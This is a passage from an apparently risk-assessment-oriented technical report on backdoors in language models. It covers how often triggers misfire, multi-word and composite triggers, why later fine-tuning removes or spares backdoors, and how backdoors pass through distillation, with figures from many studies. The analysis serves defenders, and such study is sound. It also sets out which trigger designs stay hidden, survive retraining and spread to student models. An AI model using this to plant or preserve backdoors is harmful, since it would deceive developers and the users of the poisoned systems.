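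For language models that write full answers, the published rates on ordinary inputs are much lower. Zhang and Pei ran 5,000 general-purpose Alpaca queries through three backdoored agents. The agents with a one-word trigger misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries. *MEGen* (2024), which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, reports rates of at most 1.4%, and mostly less than 0.5%, on five datasets.

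Even a 1% misfire rate is high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A tester who ran 500 ordinary requests would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one misfire, provided they could recognize it. If the backdoor makes an agent send data to an unfamiliar server, the misfire would appear in the network logs. It would also steal real data, so the expected harm should include it.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* includes a stricter test than general-purpose queries. At the 5% poisoning level, one model, Gemma, wrongly complied with about 1% of harmful requests that followed an ordinary exchange. It wrongly complied with 17% when the earlier exchange was meant to draw out the word "dormant" but the word did not appear. So the backdoor partly responded to the surrounding topic, even though its designers included matched examples without the word to prevent this.

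Yan and colleagues found little leakage from their semantic triggers to neighboring topics. The model with the Biden backdoor was 1.5 percentage points more negative about Kamala Harris than the clean model and 0.5 points more negative about Donald Trump. The largest effect came from the OpenAI backdoor, which made the model 5.3 points more negative about DeepMind. With the Python backdoor, the inserted line appeared in 3% of answers to Java questions. A few percent could still matter if users ask about the neighboring topic much more often than the trigger topic.

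Very common words can fail as triggers. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of Llama 3 8B to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the rare string "cf", the model complied with 53.5% of requests that contained the trigger and 2.3% of those that did not. With "here", the figures were 65.9% and 61.3%. The edit had in effect removed the model's safety training even when the trigger was absent, which an ordinary safety test would reveal at once.

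The method tries to leave the model's internal activity on normal inputs unchanged. Yin and colleagues conclude that this safeguard fails for "here" because the word is too entangled with normal text. When they removed the safeguard and used "cf" as the trigger, compliance without the trigger rose to 63.7%, close to the result for "here". But they edited the weights directly. A poisoned dataset can contain many normal examples with and without the word, so training on one might cause less compliance without the trigger, even when the trigger is "here".

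### Requiring several words together

An attacker can avoid some of these problems by making the backdoor fire only when several words, each of which can be ordinary, appear in the same input. If two words occur independently, the share of inputs that contain both is the product of their rates. In WildChat, "explain" appears in 5.3% of rounds and "python" in 3.9%, so both would appear in about 0.21%, roughly as often as "dormant" alone. "Enzyme" and "inflation" each appear in a little over 0.2%, and the pair would appear in about 1 round in 190,000.

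But words are rarely independent. People who ask about Python often want something explained, so the real rate for that pair is probably above 0.21%, though it can't exceed the 3.9% for "python" itself. The exact expression is

u(A and B) = u(A) · P(B given A)

where the last term is the share of inputs containing A that also contain B. The assessor should count the pair directly where the data allow it, since multiplying the two rates could be wrong by a large factor.

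Zhang and Pei took advantage of this dependence by choosing words that a target group uses together, such as OBS and Twitch, a recording program and a streaming site. The pair is common among livestreamers and rare elsewhere. Adding words made the backdoors more accurate in both directions:

| Words required | Attack success rate | False activation rate on general queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
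| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring a second trigger word makes the attacker's backdoor activate less often. Suppose one word appears in 0.1% of a million requests, and a second word appears in a fifth of those. At the rates for the smallest of the three models, the one-word backdoor fires about 945 times on its trigger and 12,000 times by mistake. The two-word version fires about 190 times on its trigger and 3,000 times by mistake. It fires less often overall, but most of its firings are still mistakes.

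The balance changes if the agent serves a specialist audience. If the first word appears in 20% of requests, as it might with an assistant for livestreamers, the two-word backdoor fires about 38,000 times on its trigger and 2,900 times by mistake. The number of mistaken firings may be too low, because many of those users would mention OBS without Twitch, and general-purpose queries hardly test that case. The attacker also controlled the whole fine-tuning process and used 2,500 examples for each trigger, which may have made the backdoor unusually precise.

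A model doesn't automatically learn that every word in a trigger is necessary, as the results for "James" and for the cinema sentence show. To teach this, Yang and colleagues added correctly labeled training examples that contained all but one of the trigger words. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) similarly trained a classifier to ignore either half of a two-part trigger on its own, mainly to defeat detection tools that try each word in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, so testing every pair takes far longer than testing every word.

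*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) argues that simply combining common words is not stealthy enough. Its attack puts some of the words in the instruction and others in the text to process, and fires only when every word is in its assigned part. The activation rate therefore depends on where the words appear as well as which words they are. Counting requests that contain all the words anywhere would give only an upper limit on that rate. If one company writes the instruction and its customers supply the text, the assessor would have to count each part separately.

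## Estimating how much later training will correct the behavior

An assessor who knows how often a trigger will fire must still estimate how much of the backdoor later training will remove. The usual assumption is that later training removes backdoors with common triggers but not those with rare ones. This assumption goes back at least to Kurita and colleagues, who used five meaningless letter pairs, such as "cf", as triggers. Each pair appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books.

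"Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models" tests backdoors triggered by letter pairs in BERT, an early language model from Google. It reports how often the letter pairs still changed a classifier's answer in the attacker's favor after the poisoned model was fine-tuned on clean data, as it would be by a downstream user. For a classifier of film reviews, the rate was 100% when the attacker had poisoned the model using the same dataset that the user later trained on, or using Yelp or Amazon reviews. The rate was only 14.5% when the attacker had used IMDb reviews, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. These figures are for plain poisoning, without the techniques the paper introduces to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning.

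Rarity can't explain the gap, because the triggers and the user's data were the same in every case. It also can't explain the effect of more aggressive training by the user. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 lowered the success rate of plain poisoning from 100% to 39.5%, and that of the paper's most durable attack from 100% to 63.1%.

Kurita and colleagues also tried the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and got a rate of 100% after fine-tuning. But Airbnb seldom appears in film reviews, so this doesn't show what happens to a name that appears often. They chose rare strings partly because they expected training to overwrite a common trigger, but none of their experiments tested one.

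### Common words that survived

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* did test it, also on BERT. Its attack ties each trigger to a fixed, abnormal pattern in the model's output. When a user later trains a classifier on top of the model, the classifier assigns that pattern to one of its categories, so inserting the trigger pushes any text toward that category. The paper measures how many times, on average, a tester has to insert the trigger before the label flips. A higher number means that later training has weakened the backdoor more.

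The experimenters planted nine ordinary words as triggers in one model and then fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews that contained those words.

| Trigger word | Appearances in the fine-tuning data | Insertions needed to flip a label |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| of | 15,937 | 2.81 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| one | 3,959 | 4.13 |
| had | 2,040 | 2.52 |
| way | 1,022 | 2.52 |
| going | 512 | 2.69 |
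| already | 256 | 3.16 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |

The backdoor with the most common trigger word survived best, and the one with the rarest did worse than most. If common triggers made backdoors easier to erase, the last column would fall steadily from top to bottom. The rank correlation between rarity and forgetting is about 0.2, so backdoors with rarer triggers were forgotten slightly more, though with nine words this could easily be chance.

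The average review in this dataset contains "the" five times. The paper reports that a few uses of the word in an ordinary sentence do not fire the backdoor, and suggests that it fires only when a text contains enough of them. But fewer than two extra insertions were enough on average, and the count must vary by more than that among ordinary reviews, so some of them may fire the backdoor without any insertions.

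Alternatively, the model may have learned to react to "the" in places where grammar doesn't allow it, since the experimenters inserted the word at random positions when planting and testing the backdoor. In that case, the actual trigger would almost never appear in the reviews, even though they contain the word 40,124 times. Under either explanation, counting the word greatly overstates how often fine-tuning exposed the model to its trigger.

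### Words that the task depends on

A second experiment in the same paper used triggers chosen by how central they were to the task. The classifier labeled reviews as positive or negative, so words like "great" and "bad" were central and words like "can" were not.

| Trigger word | Type | Appearances | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | positive | 1,303 | 4.75 |
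| best | positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | negative | 536 | 4.32 |
| disappointed | negative | 492 | 2.58 |
| one | neutral | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| can | neutral | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| have | neutral | 1,483 | 3.07 |

Later training largely removed the backdoors for "great" and "bad". To trigger the one for "bad", an attacker would have to write the word about fifteen times in a review of roughly a hundred words. The backdoor for "one" held up much better, even though "one" was more common than either word. To classify reviews, the model has to learn what "great" and "bad" imply about the label, which changes how it handles them, but it can classify reviews well without changing how it handles "one".

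Frequency does seem to matter among the words that express an opinion. The model forgot "great" most, then "love", then "best", which is also their order of frequency. The same is true of "bad", "waste" and "disappointed". Three words in each group is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if repeated appearances correct a backdoor only when the model has something to learn from the training about the trigger. However, the model forgot "best" and "disappointed" no more than it forgot the neutral words, which counts against this explanation.

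An assessor would therefore benefit from asking whether later training acts on the trigger's role in the poisoned behavior. However, these experiments used a 110-million-parameter model and one collection of product reviews, and a modern assistant learns much more from each example than a single label.

### Topics that never reappear

A trigger can also lose its effect without appearing in later training. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news from after the models' training cutoff as the trigger. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behavior removed these backdoors more readily than ones with simple triggers, although the difference was less clear in the larger model. Those examples are unlikely to include news from after the cutoff, so the models probably didn't lose the backdoors by seeing the trigger paired with good behavior.

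A more likely explanation is that a semantic trigger shares most of its features with other inputs. Almost nothing else in a model's training looks like ten unusual periods in a row, so the model can attach the bad behavior to a feature that other text doesn't have. But to infer that a headline is recent, the model has to rely on names, offices and events, most of which also occur in older text. When later training teaches good behavior on text that shares many of these features, some of that correction should carry over to the trigger.

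The same could happen with a politician. Fair answers about twenty senators train the model in how to discuss senators, and the model uses much of the same computation to answer questions about a twenty-first. As with the gradients described earlier, training that lowers the error on a fair question about one senator would then tend to raise the error on a poisoned question about another.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent, with triggers such as a place, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. Training in a second backdoor with a different trigger was alone enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two places or two languages, no original backdoor survived at full strength.

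Three details weaken this support. In some same-type cases, the old trigger now set off the new behavior, so the model was still sensitive to the trigger but had changed its response. The agents had also learned to announce each trigger with a set phrase shared by all triggers of that type, and overwriting the link from that phrase to the action might be enough to produce the result. Finally, a second backdoor differs from ordinary training data.

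There is also some evidence that training on one topic may not correct the behavior on a similar one. Yan and colleagues' backdoor for Joe Biden barely affected answers about Kamala Harris. If the model separates the two this well when it learns the slant, later training on fair answers about Harris may not do much to remove the slant about Biden. Perhaps larger models separate similar topics even better, which would fit the less clear result that Price and colleagues found in their larger model. Few experiments address this because, as Das and colleagues point out, most work on backdoors has used syntactic triggers.

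### Why rare strings are forgotten too

A backdoor with a rare trigger would be fairly safe from later training if it depended mainly on the trigger's embedding. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* tested this dependence by swapping the embeddings of a clean and a backdoored model. The backdoored model still reacted to the trigger with the clean embeddings, and the clean model behaved normally with the backdoored ones, so this backdoor was in the layers that all inputs share. Kurita and colleagues' most durable attack deliberately rewrote the trigger's embedding and may have depended on it more.

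In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rare trigger's effect weakens when later training never includes the trigger. They trained three small models to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever a film review ended with a fixed string of rare tokens. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. For comparison, they repeated the test with a trigger they had optimized to make the backdoor easy to learn.

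| Model | Rare-token trigger, before and after clean training | Optimized trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% |

None of the clean reviews contained the trigger, so they were not contradicting examples. But they came from the dataset that the experimenters had poisoned, and they taught the model to label reviews, the task the poison had taught it to refuse. Training on them is a more direct correction than training on unrelated text.

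The backdoor that fell to 0% was weak from the start, working only 46% of the time. That can't fully explain the drop, because the optimized trigger worked every time in the same model and still fell to 4%. The table provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because the triggers had different lengths in different models.

The decline was not always permanent. After training the models on clean reviews, Cui and colleagues trained them on mathematics and programming, mixed with some of the earlier reviews. The optimized trigger's success rate then rose from 4% to 17% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fell from 91% to 15% in the smallest model.

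### Two properties of the backdoor itself

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, coding agents lost most of a rare-trigger backdoor during clean training. To look for the cause, the researchers measured each backdoored model before that training. They measured the backdoor's strength, meaning the probability the model assigned to the attacker's command when the trigger was present, and whether the gradients of the backdoor and of clean coding data were aligned.

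The gradients were opposed at all three model sizes, so ordinary coding examples pushed the model away from the malicious command, at least in the first steps, even though they never contained the trigger. Training an agent to issue sensible commands at every turn presumably also affects what it does on turns where the trigger is present.

Zhan and colleagues then made variants of the 7-billion-parameter model in which the two gradients were nearly unrelated and which differed mainly in the strength of the backdoor. After the same clean training, the backdoor's success rate was 23% in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. All the variants had the same rare trigger, which never appeared in the later data, so its frequency could not have predicted the difference. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the variants also differed slightly in other ways.

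An assessor can't determine a backdoor's strength from its success rate alone. Two backdoors may both work in 100 out of 100 tests even though one model gives the malicious command a probability of 99% and the other 99.9999%. The second backdoor would probably take longer to erase.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), offers a different explanation, based on how the error changes as the weights move away from those of the backdoored model. They shifted the weights of poisoned models by controlled amounts and measured how quickly the backdoor stopped working. Plain poisoning had left the models in what they call a narrow, sharp basin, a small region of weight space in which the backdoor works. Fine-tuning for another purpose moves the weights a little, which can be enough to take the model out of the basin.

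This fills a gap in the one-step formula given earlier, which predicts no change when the gradients of the backdoor and the clean data are unrelated. That formula leaves out the curvature of the error. At the bottom of a basin the backdoor's gradient is zero, so the first-order term vanishes, but moving the weights a distance d still raises the error by about

ΔL_P ≈ ½ · k · d²

where k is the curvature in the direction of the move. To take invented numbers, suppose later training moves the weights by 0.1. If k is 10, the error rises by 0.05, and a model that was certain to give the attacker's output now gives it about 95% of the time. If k is 1,000, the error rises by 5 and the probability falls to 0.7%. (The error here is the negative logarithm of the probability.)

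Zhao and colleagues tested a natural trigger, the topic of Joe Biden, alongside two fixed strings. Their later training covered sentiment classification, mathematics and general instructions, and never included the trigger. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that many ordinary backdoors did not survive this training, while ones that the attacker had trained to have a broader basin kept a high success rate. The second finding supports the explanation, though the largest of the three models had only 1.7 billion parameters.

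*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of training on ordinary web text removed a backdoor no matter how long the attacker had spent training it in. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors last longer. The shape of the basin may help explain the difference. Longer training might lower the error at the bottom of the basin without making it wider, whereas Zhan and colleagues changed the weights in a way that could have both lowered the error and widened the basin. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

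How far the weights drift depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how different the new task is from the old one, not on how often the trigger appears. A rare string therefore avoids examples that contradict the backdoor, but its rarity doesn't protect it from drift, which would explain why Kurita and colleagues' letter pairs did so much worse at a higher learning rate.

Contradicting examples still remove a backdoor much faster than drift does. Bouger and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence, because the run that removed a backdoor and the control run that left it intact differed only in the contradicting examples. The number of contradicting examples may therefore matter far more than anything else when later training is short, but drift could remove the backdoor anyway when training is long.

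### Long triggers and short ones

Cao and colleagues found that the form of a trigger affects its survival even when it never appears in later training. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests. The trigger was either a few words or a passage longer than the request. To remove the backdoors, they trained the models on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models, and tried three amounts of this training.

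| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | After light retraining | After moderate | After heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | short | 94.7% | 42% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | long | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | short | 97.3% | 24% | 7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | long | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
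| GPT-3.5 Turbo | short | 95% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | long | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |

Moderate retraining nearly eliminated the short triggers and left the long ones at 82% or more. To explain this, Cao and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity on a harmful request with the trigger, the same request alone, and the trigger alone. A similarity of 1, the maximum, means the activity points in exactly the same direction. In one middle layer, a request with the short trigger had a similarity of 0.82 to the request alone and 0.56 to the trigger alone. With the long trigger, the figures were 0.43 and 0.79.

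With a short trigger, the model processes the input much as it would process the request alone, so training it to refuse plain requests also affects requests with the trigger attached. This training has less effect when the trigger is long, because the model's activity then mostly reflects the trigger.

The two kinds of trigger differ in more than length. Among triggers of 20 to 30 tokens, average success after light retraining ranged from 30% to 78% depending on the trigger's position in the input. More retraining could have erased more of the backdoors, but after heavy retraining the models scored 9% to 25% below the originals on a test of instruction following.

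A more recent result also indicates that plain backdoors of this type are fragile. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) presents a method for protecting them from retraining. Without the protective component, the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96.2% to 0% after retraining. With it, the backdoor was much more durable, but an attacker must control the training procedure to use the method.

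These results suggest that later training can remove a backdoor fairly easily if its trigger is a name. In a question about a politician's tax policy, most of the words concern taxes, so the model probably processes it much like the same question about somebody else. Training on good answers to similar questions should then weaken the backdoor even if they never mention the politician. If the trigger is the language of the request, it may behave more like Cao and colleagues' long passages, because it affects every word. These predictions extrapolate from experiments on strings, so an assessor would have to test them.

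### Counting the examples

For a particular pipeline, the assessor should first search every dataset used after the poisoned stage for the trigger, including misspellings, translations and indirect descriptions. If the trigger is a topic, the search needs a classifier, with the correction for mistaken flags given earlier. The assessor should then count distinct examples and record separately how often the developer repeats each one, because repetition seems to add little. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, 25 passes through the same reviews left most triggers working, whereas 512,000 different reviews neutralized the attack.

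The next step is to read a random sample and sort the examples into contradicting, neutral and reinforcing ones. Neutral examples contain the trigger but give the model no occasion to show the poisoned behavior. Reinforcing examples have answers that resemble what the poison taught. The table shows this sorting for a poison that makes an assistant hostile toward a politician.

| Later training example | Category |
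|---|---|
| A request to sort a list of names, one of which is the politician's | Neutral |
| A question about the politician's record, with a balanced answer | Contradicting |
| A request to correct the spelling in an email that mentions the politician | Neutral, or weakly contradicting if the poison would have added a hostile remark |
| A question about the politician's record, with a sneering answer | Reinforcing |
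| A request for a satirical poem about the politician, with the poem | Uncertain; it may teach hostility only when a user asks for it |

An example's category depends on both its text and the poison. If the poison made the model refuse to discuss the politician, the sneering answer would be a contradicting example.

What the assessor examines also depends on the training method. In SFT, the assessor can judge each answer by itself. In preference training, a pair of answers contradicts the slant most clearly if the better answer is fair and the worse one is hostile. If both are fair and differ only in length, the pair barely contradicts the slant, although DPO would still make the better answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the assessor has to look at what the grader penalizes instead. A program that checks only whether an answer is numerically correct would not penalize an insult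 beside the right number.

### A worked count

Suppose a developer uses 1 million examples in later training, and 3,000 of them contain the surname of an invented politician. The assessor reads a random sample of 300 of these.

| Category | In the sample of 300 | Estimate for all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else with the same surname | 60 | 600 |
| Neutral | 204 | 2,040 |
| Contradicting | 30 | 300 |
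| Reinforcing | 6 | 60 |

A second search, for the politician's office and nickname, finds another 200 examples that don't contain the surname. The assessor reads them all and finds 80 contradicting examples and no reinforcing ones, which brings the totals to about 380 contradicting and 60 reinforcing. If each reinforcing example cancels one contradicting example, which is only a rough assumption, the net number of contradicting examples is about 320.

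With K = 200 in the formula for expected harm, 320 contradicting examples leave about 20% of the attack success rate. If an assessor had counted all 3,000 search results as contradicting, they would have calculated that only 0.00003% survives and dismissed the poison.

The estimate is uncertain even if the formula is right. If 30 of 300 sampled examples contradict the behavior, the full set could contain about 210 to 420 such examples. Survival could then be between 11% and 31%, before allowing for errors in the count of reinforcing examples. Reading more examples would narrow this range, but it can't show how much each one corrects the behavior.

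### Measuring the effect by fine-tuning

To estimate how much later training will correct the behavior, the assessor can plant a harmless stand-in for the poison in a copy of the model and put the copy through that training. If the trigger is a politician, the stand-in could be a recognizable stylistic habit that appears only in answers about that person. Comparing two training runs separates forgetting from correction. One run uses the later data as it is, and the other replaces every example that contains the trigger with one that doesn't, so that the number of steps stays the same.

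*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes another condition that would be useful here, in which defenders who know the trigger insert it into ordinary prompts and keep the correct answers. Training on this data shows how fast the backdoor disappears when every example with the trigger contradicts it. Comparing that run with one on the actual later data would show whether the examples that a reader judged to contradict the backdoor did weaken it.

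Suppose the stand-in backdoor for the invented politician works 60% of the time at first. After the run without the trigger, it works 45% of the time, and after the run on the full data, 12%. Forgetting alone would leave three quarters of the original success rate. The examples that mention the politician remove nearly three quarters of what is left, and overall survival is 20%. The assessor can also work out K from the two final rates:

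K = 320 / ln(45 / 12) ≈ 242

This is close to the assumed 200, but it is an average for the examples in this dataset and could be quite different for another trigger or learning rate.

The stand-in has to resemble the feared poison in strength and behavior as well as in its trigger. Zhan and colleagues' variants ended anywhere between 23% and 95% after the same later training data, so it makes sense to plant the stand-in at several strengths and report the range. Behavior matters because a stylistic habit may be easier or harder to correct than a political slant. A developer who can't afford to repeat the full training could use a smaller model or fewer steps, but drift grows with the length of training, so a short run would underestimate it.

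The assessor should also note who wrote each answer in the sample, because a poisoned model could have written far more reinforcing examples than the 60 counted here.

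## When the poisoned model writes the later training data

Later training corrects a backdoor only if the answers in the training data are right, and developers increasingly have models write those answers. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers and may also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Developers also make synthetic data by having one model answer a list of prompts and training another on the results. If the answering model has a backdoor, every prompt containing the trigger can add an example of the poisoned behavior. The next model therefore learns the backdoor when the trigger is common, but has little to learn it from when none of the prompts contain the trigger.

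In the formula for expected harm, the exponent changes sign:

exp(−c·t·N / K) becomes exp(+r·t·N / K)

Here r is the share of trigger-bearing examples that reinforce the behavior minus the share that contradict it. This applies to a model that already has the backdoor, and only until its success rate reaches 100%. A student that starts clean has to learn the backdoor first, so a better estimate for it is

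H = Q · u · p · (1 − exp(−t·N / K))

where p is the share of trigger-bearing answers that show the poisoned behavior, and K is the number of trigger-bearing examples that brings the student 63% of the way to p. The table reuses the invented assistant with 1 billion requests a day, 1 million later examples and K = 200, and sets p to 1.

| Trigger's frequency in use and in later training | Firings a day if a clean source writes the answers | Firings a day in a new student if the poisoned model writes them |
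|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 995 | 5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,700 | 993,000 |
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 10 million |

The two columns are equal at a trigger frequency of about 1 in 7,200. For triggers more common than that, model-written answers are the greater danger, and the peak in the middle disappears.

### How much developers rely on model-written answers

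Distillation is now routine. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families also used distillation. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 used a newer form, in which the student model writes the answers and the teacher model scores them. Olmo 3, whose preference data includes answers by a Qwen3 model, is a well-documented open example of distillation.

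In many of these pipelines, the teacher is the developer's own larger model. An outsider would first have to poison that model's training data, but could then reach every smaller model the developer distills from it. Downloading a teacher from a stranger is riskier, and most of the experiments below assume the developer has done so.

### Common words and rare strings

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, first tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They distilled each poisoned teacher model into a clean student using the prompts from Alpaca, where the trigger words were rare or absent. The attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time in every student. Five of the backdoors were already weak in the teachers, where they worked 10% to 37% of the time. The sixth is therefore the most informative, since it worked 93%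 of the time in the teacher and 2% in the student.

They then designed backdoors to survive distillation. Each one fired when three particular words appeared together. They chose these words from the dataset they expected the student to train on. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and another made it answer in French.

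The experimenters compared several ways of choosing the words, including the most frequent words in the dataset, frequent words that never all occur in the same example, and words absent from the dataset. The attack tended to succeed more often in the student when the words were more frequent, most clearly in the French task, but no method was best for every dataset.

For Alpaca, the trigger was its three most frequent words. The teacher complied with 99% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and the student with 23.9%. The French backdoor fired 92.1% of the time in the teacher and 62.8% in the student. Without the trigger, both students showed the behavior only 1.9% of the time.

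All three words appear together in 128 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so the student rarely saw the full trigger. De Muri and colleagues argue that each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the poisoned behavior, and that a student trained to match those probabilities picks up the shift over thousands of examples. To test this, they removed every example containing any of the words, then gradually put those examples back. Attack success rose, mostly because of examples with exactly one of the words. The growing dataset may explain part of the rise, since in a separate test a second pass through the data raised attack success on harmful requests from 12.8% to 23.9%.

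They also distilled the same teachers on other datasets. Dividing their word counts by each dataset's size gives a rough measure of recurrence.

| Student's training data | Appearances of the three words per 100 examples | Attack success, French | Attack success, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 33 | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca (general) | 27 | 62.8% | 23.9% |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 11 | 13.4% | 7.8% |
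| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 9 | 10.6% | 24.0% |

The French backdoor transferred far better to the two datasets where the words were common. The results in the last column are less convincing. Training on mathematics weakened the student's refusals so much that it complied with 20% of harmful requests even when the teacher was clean. On the programming data and the real conversations, students of a clean teacher complied with about 9%, so there the trigger only raised the compliance of a student that refused unusually often to about the normal rate.

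Frequency also can't fully explain transfer, because one-word triggers transferred poorly in the harmful-request task. Raising the student's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased attack success on harmful requests from 23.9% to 59.6%, but somewhat reduced the student's general ability. When the later data is clean, a higher learning rate tends to erase a backdoor, so the same setting can strengthen or weaken it depending on whether the poisoned model wrote the answers.

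### Copying answers and copying probabilities

Whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student also depends on what the student copies. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them into students using 3,000 ordinary prompts. Students that learned only from the teacher's written answers refused 1.3% of triggered requests on average, down from 2.2% before distillation. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5% when the trigger was three words common in the prompts, and between 6.5% and 46% when it was a rare string or an arbitrary number.

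So common words again transferred better, but 46% is high for a string that ordinary prompts should almost never contain. That figure also seems to conflict with *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which used a rare two-letter string to trigger a fixed refusal in three model families. When no distillation prompt contained the string, the student models reacted to it no more than to other two-letter strings.

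The two studies measured refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal sentence. Mansurov and colleagues found that their own students never gave the exact sentence, even when a judge model classed 85.5% of the answers as refusals, so an exact match might have missed the transfer. But Mansurov and colleagues didn't test unrelated strings, so their students may have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained something odd. Until a study uses both a judge model and unrelated strings, it is unclear how much of a rare-string backdoor can pass to a student that never sees the string.

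A rare string can pass to the student if an attacker gets it into the prompts. Sumit and colleagues added a rare string to the end of some of the 3,000 prompts. A Qwen student learned essentially nothing specific to the trigger from 60 such prompts, but with 150 it refused 95% of triggered requests. It also refused 44% of requests ending in a different two-letter string. The jump between 60 and 150 prompts looks more like a threshold than the smooth curve in the formula.

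The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well without a poisoned teacher, when they were trained on human-written answers plus 150 poisoned examples. A developer who checks only the teacher could therefore miss the backdoor.

### When the student writes the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student answers each prompt itself. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The training data does not have to contain any poisoned answers.

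*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* used uncommon words such as "atlas" as triggers and about 10,000 prompts per run. When 0.5% of the prompts (around 50) contained the trigger, students complied with 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered harmful requests, depending on the models. Taken at face value, these results imply a K between about 40 and 130, so the table's value of 200 may understate how fast a student learns.

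At 2%, attack success reached 89.2% in one pair of models. Three ordinary methods, which trained the student on fixed answers from the teacher, gave 53% to 62% with the same models and prompts. One of the three used only the teacher's written text and still reached 56.7%, whereas the text-only students of Mansurov and colleagues inherited nothing. The results probably differ because some of the prompts in this experiment contained the trigger, so the teacher's answers showed the poisoned behavior.

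To find out how a backdoor spreads when the student writes the answers, the researchers discarded every harmful answer the student produced. The backdoor still transferred. It nearly disappeared, however, when they made the teacher's probabilities the same for matching prompts with and without the trigger. For a possible next token v, the signal is

δ(v) = log( q_T(v) / q_C(v) )

where q_T is the teacher's probability with the trigger and q_C the probability without it. Suppose the student starts to refuse a triggered request. The poisoned teacher gives the words of the refusal a low probability, so training makes the student less likely to refuse next time, even though nobody has shown it a harmful answer.

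Luo and colleagues found that the length of training matters as much as the number of triggered prompts. They added triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones and distilled Qwen2.5 teachers into students. With 30 triggered prompts, attack success reached about 67% in a 3-billion-parameter student and 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, each taught by a model of its own size. In students smaller than their teachers, attack success stayed near zero with 30 triggered prompts but reached 52% and 98% with 100.

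With only 10 triggered prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student showed almost no backdoor after 8 passes through the data, then reached 67% after 16. Repeating clean examples seems to add little when correcting a backdoor, but here repetition greatly strengthened the backdoor, perhaps because the student writes a new answer to the same prompt on each pass. An assessor who counts only distinct prompts could therefore underestimate the risk, and a test partway through training could show no backdoor.

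### Topics in synthetic data

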